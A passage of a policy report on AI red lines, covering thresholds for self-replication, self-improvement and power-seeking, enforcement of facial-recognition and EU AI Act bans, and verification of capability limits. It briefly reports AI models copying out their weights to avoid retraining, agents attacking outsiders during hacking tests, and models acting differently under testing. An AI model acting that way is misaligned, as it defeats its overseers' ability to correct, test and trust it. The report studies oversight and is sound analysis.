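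Inclination also changes with circumstances. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the set-up, against 0.5% in a comparison condition. A tester who used only the comparison condition might have concluded that the model was nearly harmless. A test of ability can also reveal an inclination by accident, as AISI found when agents attacked outsiders during its hacking tests.

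An AI agent may still do something dangerous in use even if it never did so in testing. If an agent never seizes a server in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that does a million tasks a day could seize up to 3,000 servers a day. This estimate assumes that its daily work resembles the trials.

Even when an agent acquires something, its reason may be unclear. One test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* requires agents to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. An agent that responds by making more copies of itself may be protecting itself or doing what a good system administrator would do, and its actions could be identical in either case.

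The Beijing scientists' rule against acting to "unduly" increase power would be very hard to apply, because someone has to decide how much power is appropriate for an agent. A narrower rule could forbid agents to acquire money, computing power or access beyond limits their operator set beforehand. Inspectors could check compliance from logs without guessing at motives. The narrower rule would not cover an agent that gained influence within its limits, for example by persuading its operator to raise them.

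The general evidence for power-seeking is still thin. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that would contribute to it, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and called loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the event. No study they reviewed was realistic enough to show much about how models behave in ordinary use. Three of the six authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, so the group is not inclined to dismiss the danger. They also doubt that researchers could responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous properties, because testing escape, for example, would require giving the model a real opportunity to escape.

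### Where self-improvement begins

A threshold for recursive self-improvement has a different problem, because developers may already have passed several of the points where it could be set. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said in a securities filing that the share was over 90% by September. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expects that each Claude could eventually build the next one "without human involvement".

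An AI system can write most of a developer's code while leading much less of its research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A law that applied once AI did half of a developer's work would already cover Anthropic if the regulator measured the share of code AI wrote, but not if it measured the share of projects AI led.

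The two shares also don't measure how fast AI is improving. In a research project that would take people 100 days, AI might do 80 days' worth of the work and leave people the other 20. If the AI finishes its part in eight days, the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times as fast. If it needs 60 days, the project takes 80 days and runs only 1.25 times as fast. AI does 80% of the work in both cases, but only the first looks anything like the runaway acceleration that campaigners fear.

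The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mostly expected automation to come in stages. AI would first make researchers faster, then take over parts of projects while people chose the direction, and finally run whole cycles of research alone. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good ideas for them, often expecting the ideas to be harder to automate. This suggests setting the threshold at the point where AI starts choosing the research. That would track the danger more closely than measuring how much code AI writes, but it would be hard to enforce, because a manager who approves the AI's proposals without reading them is still officially in charge.

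One participant thought there would be no clear moment and described the process as "much more gradual" than people imagine. If so, any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit. An arbitrary threshold can still work well enough, as speed limits do, but speed is easier to measure than dangerous AI capabilities.

The nearest equivalent for AI would be the rate of progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its highest level for self-improvement at roughly the point where AI can do the work of a superhuman researcher, or where it lets the company develop new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. This is much closer to the real concern than the share of code written by AI, but the speed criterion can be confirmed only after those months have passed. A company that doubled its computing power would also speed up, so someone would have to work out how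 much of the acceleration came from AI.

### How companies and laws word their thresholds

Companies define their thresholds by ability and have changed them. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company reduced it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 it dropped replication from those thresholds, as Air and colleagues describe. OpenAI likewise moved replication to a research category that doesn't hold up a release. A company can defend this by arguing that copying does no harm unless a model also tends to do it and can avoid removal. But these companies dropped the threshold for the most clearly defined capability at about the time models acquired it.

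Anthropic and OpenAI both have weapons thresholds based on how much a model would help novices, meaning people with a basic technical background. Anthropic's threshold requires that the model "significantly" help them, and OpenAI's requires that the help be "meaningful". Neither word is precise enough to determine whether the result of the hypothetical trial above would meet the threshold.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, names four risks they must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It treats self-replication, self-improvement and power-seeking as possible sources of loss of control, so none of them has its own threshold. Developers must define their own risk levels in measurable terms.

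California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, including expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction and a model evading its developer's or user's control.

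| Text | A model that can copy itself | A model that helps novices make weapons | AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Forbidden if it can do so without human approval and help | Forbidden if the help is substantial | Forbidden if it can improve itself without human approval and help |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A subject for research | Stronger safeguards if the help is meaningful | Stronger safeguards, in two steps |
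| EU Code of Practice | Assess it as a source of loss of control | Assess whether it significantly lowers the barriers | Assess it as a source of loss of control |
| SB 53 | Relevant if escape could cause harm on the stated scale | Relevant if the help is expert-level and the harm on the stated scale | Not named as a cause |

Only the Beijing statement is a set of prohibitions, and it has no legal force. SB 53 has the clearest numbers, and a court could apply them easily after a disaster. But a developer has to estimate in advance whether its model could contribute to 50 deaths, which is harder than measuring whether the model can copy itself. Company thresholds are easier to test for, but they measure harm less directly.

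The laws also leave the method of measurement largely open. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts disagree about what it means. Two developers with the same trial result, ten successes against five, could therefore reach opposite conclusions about their models, and a regulator would struggle to show that either had broken the rules.

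## How breaches of use bans are found and punished

An employer that scores its staff's moods, or a police force that uses a neighbouring force's facial recognition, seldom tells the people affected. Someone else has to discover the breach, prove who was responsible and have the power to act. Journalists have found several of the best-known breaches by reading official records. Courts and regulators can punish offenders within their jurisdiction if a case reaches them.

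### Records, and what nobody writes down

Police in some cities that ban facial recognition have asked other agencies to run searches for them. The Washington Post found in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked other agencies to attempt at least five face searches since the city's ban in 2019. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do it for them* reports that some requests went to a regional intelligence centre and others to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which also has a ban, made 13 requests to a neighbouring department.

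San Francisco's ordinance forbids its agencies to use facial recognition software or information obtained from it, so sending a photograph elsewhere to be searched also violates the ordinance. The department's spokesman told the Post that the requests had violated it, but the city imposed no penalty.

PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024) says the reporters worked from public-records requests and documents from anonymous sources. But San Francisco's elected supervisors already had the evidence. The Post's article, as quoted by Techdirt, says its information on the five searches came from a summary the police had given the supervisors the year before. The breaches in this case were easy to discover, but no one had a duty to act on them.

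The counts of five and 13 are also minimums, because a records request finds only what officers wrote down. A search done as a favour is harder to trace than a software purchase, which leaves invoices and council votes. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reviewed 17 local bans and found police who thought they could still use the technology. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the FBI published photographs of rioters, and Miami's police assigned two detectives to run them through Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of faces copied from the internet. Any of those rioters could have lived in a city with a ban, but a city's ban binds only its own staff.

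Compulsory reporting is supposed to fill the gap, but it relies on the police to report themselves. New Orleans allowed its officers to use facial recognition only to investigate violent crime, and required them to tell the city council when they did. But for two years, officers received live alerts on their phones from street cameras run by Project NOLA, a private nonprofit. *New Orleans police secretly used facial recognition to monitor streets*, which summarizes another Washington Post investigation, reports at least 34 arrests, some of them for nonviolent offences. The police did not tell the council about this. The superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025.

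A council that receives no reports can't tell whether its police are obeying the rule or hiding a breach. It would do better to ask the agency that ran the search for them. If Daly City police run a search for San Francisco, there is a second record in Daly City, where the search was probably legal and nobody had much reason to conceal it. An auditor could compare the two cities' files, or take a random sample of arrests and ask how officers first identified each suspect.

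### Letting people sue

A 2008 Illinois law forbids private companies to collect fingerprints or face measurements without written consent, and victims enforce it themselves by suing. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent breach or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The state's Supreme Court held in 2019 that they need not show any further harm. This makes cases far easier to bring, since few people could say how a stored face template had harmed them. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim over software that suggested names for the faces in its users' photographs.

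Fixed damages can also become excessive, and how a legislature counts breaches can matter more than the sum it sets for each one. In 2023 the same court decided that every scan was a separate breach. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose staff used their fingerprints to log in at work, was the defendant and estimated that it could owe some 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. The following year legislators limited each person to one payment, without changing what the law forbade. At $5,000 each, 9,500 people could then claim at most $47.5 million.

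The Illinois law exempts government agencies, so it would not help someone whom the police arrested after a false match. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, had no ban on facial recognition to rely on either. He learned that software was involved only because a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. If the detective had said nothing, Williams might have sued over a careless line-up without ever knowing that it began with a software match.

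His settlement with the city in June 2024 included $300,000 and new rules for the police. Detroit's police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows from a match without independent evidence. They also had to review every case since 2017 in which they had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The lawsuit therefore created a use ban rather than enforcing an existing one. The ban is much narrower than San Francisco's, but it came with an audit and court oversight, which San Francisco's did not.

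The best-known European case ended in a weaker remedy. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident backed by the campaign group Liberty, challenged South Wales Police after its live facial recognition cameras scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the scanning unlawful because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras, the force had not adequately assessed the privacy risks, and it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased.

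But the judges also held that the interference with Bridges's privacy was proportionate. They issued a declaration and imposed no fine, and the force rewrote its policies and resumed using the cameras. Police mostly learned from the judgment how to scan lawfully, which is little help to people who object to the scanning itself.

### Regulators, and a company they couldn't reach

A regulator doesn't have to wait for a victim and can demand documents that a journalist would never see, but it can still be slow. Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of American pharmacies from 2012 to 2020 and discouraged staff from telling customers. Reuters exposed the programme in July 2020, but the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, didn't bring its case until December 2023.

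The regulator barred Rite Aid from using the technology for five years and made it delete the photographs it had collected and any software developed from them, but did not fine it. Deletion is a good remedy for this kind of breach because it takes away what the company gained, whereas a fine may let the company pay to keep it. The ban affected Rite Aid for less than two years because the company closed its last stores in October 2025.

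European regulators have had a much harder time with Clearview AI. Its business depends on copying images of faces from websites and social media without consent, and five data protection authorities have fined it for this.

| Country | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | No announced payment |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million (2022) | A tribunal cancelled it in 2023; a higher one revived the case in 2025 |
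| Greece | €20 million (2022) | No announced payment |
| France | €20 million (2022) | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | The company said Dutch authorities had no jurisdiction over it |

The four EU countries' penalties total €95.7 million. By October 2025, when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, no authority had announced collecting any of it. Clearview is an American company without an office in the EU, so authorities there have no premises to search and no obvious assets to seize.

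Authorities had more success with Clearview's customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. The fine was tiny compared with those on the company, but a police force can't ignore its own country's regulator.

Clearview also proved easier to restrain in the United States, where it is based. The ACLU sued it under the Illinois law, and in 2022 the company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses nationwide, and to any public body in Illinois for five years. In a separate class action, Clearview could not afford to pay the people whose faces it had taken, so in 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gives them a 23% stake in the company. The stake was then worth about $52 million, and the claimants will get more if the business grows.

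The EU's ban on untargeted scraping, in force since February 2025, targets companies like this one, and its maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover is higher than any fine in the table. But the company hasn't paid those fines, so a larger one would have no effect on it.

### Who can punish a breach of Article 5

Even for companies within reach, a high maximum fine deters little if nobody inspects. Suppose a call-centre operator gains €500,000 a year from a banned emotion-reading tool. If a regulator inspects one such company in a hundred each year and always finds the tool, the fine would have to exceed €50 million to make breaking the law unprofitable on average. The law permits a fine that large only for companies with annual turnover above about €700 million. If the regulator inspected one company in ten, the fine would have to exceed only €5 million. Complaints from workers would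 raise the odds of getting caught, though workers can complain only about software they know of.

Such tools seem to be on the market. Scott (2026), in *EU AI Act Shock*, complained in April that vendors were still selling dashboards that put emoji faces beside call-centre agents' names, based on the sound of their voices. Advertisements are public, so this should be among the easiest breaches to find. But an advertisement may not prove much by itself, because a client could lawfully use similar software on its customers instead of its staff.

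Most of the power to punish breaches lies with national authorities, which EU countries had to name by 2 August 2025. Some were late, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a week before the deadline not every country had formally confirmed its choice. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) found that in April 2026 only Denmark, Finland and Italy had a national AI law, and another nine countries had proposals. Nine countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. Most of the countries surveyed planned to divide the work among several bodies.

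The ban on AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent took effect at the start of December, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. A week earlier, 81 members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission asking it to enforce the ban from the first day without waiting for complaints, and to investigate Meta, according to a press release from the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026). Austria had still not named an authority, almost 16 months after the deadline for doing so.

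The members also listed Belgium and Croatia as lacking a proper framework. Belgium's digital minister had backed the new ban in negotiations, but The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that the law empowering a Belgian regulator to enforce the ban was still waiting for a parliamentary vote, with no date set. She explained that Belgium had chosen to involve several authorities and had to appoint each one formally. The ban still applies to companies in these countries, but they have less reason to fear enforcement.

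Sexual deepfakes are a good test of whether regulators will look for breaches themselves, since much of the evidence is on the open web. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known to host sexual deepfakes. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to such material. Eight, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 had pages on "gateway" sites, which put a link to an undressing app next to a politician's portrait or biography.

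A research group did this with a customised Google search, which a regulator could repeat every month. Under the rules in force before the ban, victims were expected to find and report the images themselves. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to act on their own initiative and the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of models that anyone can download. They warn that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based offshore. Regulators would then face the Clearview problem with hundreds of companies instead of one. The researchers would therefore put duties on app stores, payment firms and web hosts that have a presence in Europe.

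### Denmark goes first

Denmark has gone further than most countries. Its law took effect on 2 August 2025 and so far deals only with enforcing Article 5, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains. The Danish Agency for Digital Government supervises the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition, according to its guidance, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The data protection authority supervises the bans on crime prediction and on sorting people by biometric data.

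A 2024 draft of the law, published by Denmark's parliament, Folketinget, let supervisors demand any information they considered necessary and inspect at any time without a court order. The penalties are purely financial, and *EU AI Act implementation* gives a limitation period of five years. Such a long period is useful because the public may not learn of these breaches for years. New Orleans's alerts ran for two years before the public heard of them, and Rite Aid's cameras ran for eight.

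In September 2026 Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices. Telemarketing was apparently among the industries it inspected. That is a sensible place to start, because telemarketing firms record their staff's voices all day and are likely customers for software that claims to detect emotions in speech. An inspector can ask to see the software and its settings, whereas an employee whose manager raises concerns about her attitude might not know that software prompted them.

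Inspections like these are useful even when they find nothing illegal. If regulators choose companies at random and publish how many were breaking the rules, everyone can estimate how common breaches are, which they can't do from complaints. For example, if inspectors found no banned systems at 60 randomly chosen companies, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 companies was using one, assuming the inspectors would have recognised it.

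### What most bans leave out

Elsewhere, legislators often forbid a practice without arranging for anyone to look for breaches. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions by the end of July 2026. Of these, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. Half of the use bans and two fifths of the capability bans name some means of detecting a breach.

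Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% include nothing about how to detect a breach. Among the rest, more than half leave the monitoring to the organisation that the rule is meant to restrain, and another 30% don't make clear who should do it. Only 14% of them, or about eight prohibitions, give the job to somebody else, such as the police in Taiwan or a returning officer in Singapore.

Of 39 absolute bans, 27 name no means of detecting breaches, a much higher share than among conditional bans. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or bad publicity, while conditional bans usually belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors.

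If a law bans an AI use that leaves no visible trace but doesn't name an inspector, finding breaches depends on luck or leaks. A job applicant may not know that a hidden score ruled them out, and a pedestrian may not know that a camera checked their face. Burglary laws don't need to say who should detect burglaries, because a householder comes home to a broken window.

The study has large gaps. It leaves out China and the United States, and so omits the Illinois law and all American city bans. It also excludes defence and national security, including autonomous weapons, and doesn't count court rulings such as the one against South Wales Police. The 20 jurisdictions are not a random sample, and the researchers based their categories partly on EU law, which helps the EU score well.

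More importantly, the study records what legal texts say, not how they are enforced. It can therefore underrate a country whose police energetically enforce a short criminal statute. It can also overrate a country that lacks the staff to enforce its rules. For example, the EU names a means of detection for most of its prohibitions, which apply in Austria, but at the end of November Austria had nobody to carry out the detection.

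## How a capability limit can be verified and enforced

A developer can break a limit on dangerous abilities without harming anyone or knowing it has done so. Somebody therefore has to test the model to find a breach, and somebody else needs the power to act on the result. Developers have done most of the testing so far. Outsiders gained much better access in autumn 2026, a few months after the European Commission gained the power to demand access.

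### What a test can prove

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers give a model a harmful task, or a safe one that needs the same skills, and record whether it succeeds. One clear success proves that the model has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may not have found a way to get the model to use it, and models can behave differently when they detect a test.

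Failing to find a dangerous ability is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks it when the testers are better at finding it. Suppose they examine 200 models, half of which have the ability, and detect it in 70% of the models that have it. They catch 70 of the 100 dangerous models and pass the other 30, along with the 100 harmless ones, so 23% of the 130 models that pass are dangerous. If the testers detected the ability 95% of the time, only five of the 105 models that passed would be dangerous, or about 5%.

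A regulator could estimate testers' detection rate by training some models to have a harmless ability and hide it, then counting how often the testers find it. A law could then require developers to have their models tested by people whose detection rate is known. Developers could meet this requirement, but nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability.

Measurements can also depend on the testers' judgement. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handles software tasks, it reported that the result depended heavily on its methodological choices (METR, 2026). Two honest testers could therefore put the same model on different sides of a legal threshold.

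### Testing before release is too narrow

For that evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. OpenAI had praised outside testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) as a protection against blind spots, but a company that approves the findings can keep some of them from the public.

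Tests of a finished model also miss what happened during its development. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it benefits if companies accept this argument, but the summer's incidents support the argument.

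In a pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

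OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These pilots differ a lot in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at training, testing and internal use, and at whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, rather than of its models. Reviewing the tests is useful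 because a bad test can make an unsafe model look safe.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that many safety researchers think the company's pilot program falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and the company accepted them voluntarily.

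The public needs outside evaluators to be able to publish their evidence as well as get access to it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first big report from inside the company, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

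That fear is reasonable, since good evidence of how AI speeds up research may also show a rival how to do it. But redacting the evidence leaves readers relying on METR's word. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. A regulator could do better by reading the full evidence in confidence.

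The companies chose their own evaluators, and none of these evaluators can stop a company from training or releasing a model. If they find a dangerous capability, they can tell the company and publish as much as their agreement with it allows. These arrangements are good ways to discover a breach, but somebody else has to enforce the limit.

### What Brussels can demand

The European Commission has had that power over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains the three steps available to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

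1. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information, such as technical records and test results.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code. It can take this step when the documents are not enough, or when the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk.
3. Under Article 93, it can order a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

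Before the second or third step, the AI Office may hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. A company that breaks the rules, including by refusing a request for information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

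One central regulator also avoids a problem with the EU's use bans, most of which depend on national authorities that some countries still haven't appointed. But that regulator, the AI Office, is small. It had 145 staff in July, with 38 of them working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed hiring another 38 people if the 2027 budget allows.

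Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million of the EU's AI Office, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and at least two people left the AI Office for the institute in a single year. But the institute tests models by agreement with their developers and, unlike the AI Office, can't order a company to withdraw one.

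The AI Office has started to use its powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked those with systemic-risk models extra questions about their safety duties. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had attacked outsiders during tests.

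Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during research.

The suspected offence is poor risk management, and nobody suggests that building a model that can hack breaks the Act, so a win for the Commission would not enforce a capability limit. The Commission could enforce one with much the same powers, but legislators would have to specify a test result that obliges it to order a model's withdrawal, which is now at its discretion.

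Discretion also exposes the Commission to pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. A fixed limit would give officials less room to back down.

### What American law can stop

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be 3%, or $1.5 billion. Neither state has set a capability level that no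 model may reach.

The sponsors of these laws don't think the laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and three other legislators from New York, Illinois and California asked frontier developers to agree immediately on a pace of development that third parties could verify. They still want governments to act, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act.

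On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes warnings about the danger from the companies' leaders.

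A court order would be binding and wouldn't need a new law. But the judge would have to define "most advanced" and find someone able to check compliance, and the order would bind only the companies in the case. The leaders' warnings are also weaker evidence than a test result showing that a particular model is dangerous, because they show only that the companies foresaw a danger in general.

Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies being sued, wants Congress to give the government the power to block risky training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules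 that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

A power to block training would fill the biggest gap in the other American measures, because it could stop a company before a dangerous model exists. But officials would have to rely on forecasts, since nobody can test a model before it is trained. They could reduce the guesswork by requiring developers to stop at set points during training, test the partly trained model and get permission to continue. The waiting period is easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to know when the stronger model was ready and when staff began using it for research.

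### How states could check each other

National laws will not reassure a government that fears a rival is secretly training a stronger model. Two technical papers examine how states could check one another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that governments are determined to cooperate but that some will cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and focuses on work that uses thousands of AI chips for months.

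Both papers focus on monitoring chips, because training a frontier model takes a great many of them. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, since only a few companies make advanced chips.

| Method | What it could establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay in their data centres | Possible now, if states admit inspectors |
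| Protected whistleblowing and staff interviews | Almost any breach that employees know about | Nearly ready, but accomplices may lie |
| National intelligence agencies | Hidden chips, data centres or projects | In use for other treaties, but hard for others to verify |
| Power meters and other sensors | The declared work matches the electricity used | Needs research |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | The chips did only the declared work | Needs research |
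| Security features built into chips | A reliable log of what each chip did | Some exist, but a determined state might defeat them |

The last three rows matter because counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. A data centre could keep a register of its work and let inspectors re-run random pieces of it. If 5% of the register were false, inspectors who re-ran 60 pieces would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry. But a cheat might design fake entries that pass the check, a problem Baker and colleagues list as unsolved. The two states would also need a data centre that both trust to re-run the work without leaking secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

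Limiting the connections between chips might be simpler. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with one another but allow very little data in or out. The group could still serve customers, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see anyone's code.

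Some of the AI researchers Field and colleagues interviewed feared that enforcing red lines would require unjustifiable surveillance. Baker and colleagues' approach partly addresses this concern by leaving out people with a few chips at home. But a state could spread a secret training run over many smaller data centres, and inspectors might then have to monitor sites with only 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues also mention that better lie detectors, a technology rights advocates want to ban, might help with staff interviews, though they warn that governments could abuse them.

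### Why the size of a training run is easier to check

A limit on the size of a training run is easier to verify than a limit on abilities, because inspectors can calculate how much computation a known set of chips could have done. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of its maximum, does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^25 operations, the size at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, would therefore take about 290,000 chip-days, for example 29 days on 10,000 chips.

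The lower the limit on computation, the more precisely inspectors have to account for how chips are used. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the other 5% would be enough for six secret runs of 10^25 operations each. To rule out even one, they would have to account for more than 99%. A limit of 10^27 operations would be far easier to verify, because a secret run of that size would use nearly four fifths of the year's capacity.

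A treaty could instead forbid any model that can help an amateur make a pathogen. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties with checking whether a model complies. Inspectors have to be sure they are testing the right model, since a state could hand over a weaker one. The test must not let inspectors steal the model or let the developer rig the result. The test also has to be good enough to find the ability if the model has it.

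Secure areas on chips could help with the first two. A chip could run a test that both sides have approved without revealing either side's secrets to the other, and could confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of these techniques to be available soon, though they thought existing chips might not withstand attacks by a capable intelligence service. Security features can't improve a weak test, however, and Scher and Thiergart warned that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify well even if engineers solve the security problems.

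A capability limit also has to cover changes made to a model after testing. New tools or additional training may give it the forbidden ability without another large training run. By contrast, the number of operations used in a finished training run is fixed.

Size is only a rough guide to danger, so limiting it is an imprecise safeguard. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could reach that ability with an eighth of the computation needed today and stay within the limit. Baker and colleagues make the more general point that even if inspectors verify perfectly that a state obeyed a technical rule, it would take a separate analysis to show that the rule reduces the danger. Governments could lower the limit as methods improve, but each reduction would make compliance harder to verify.

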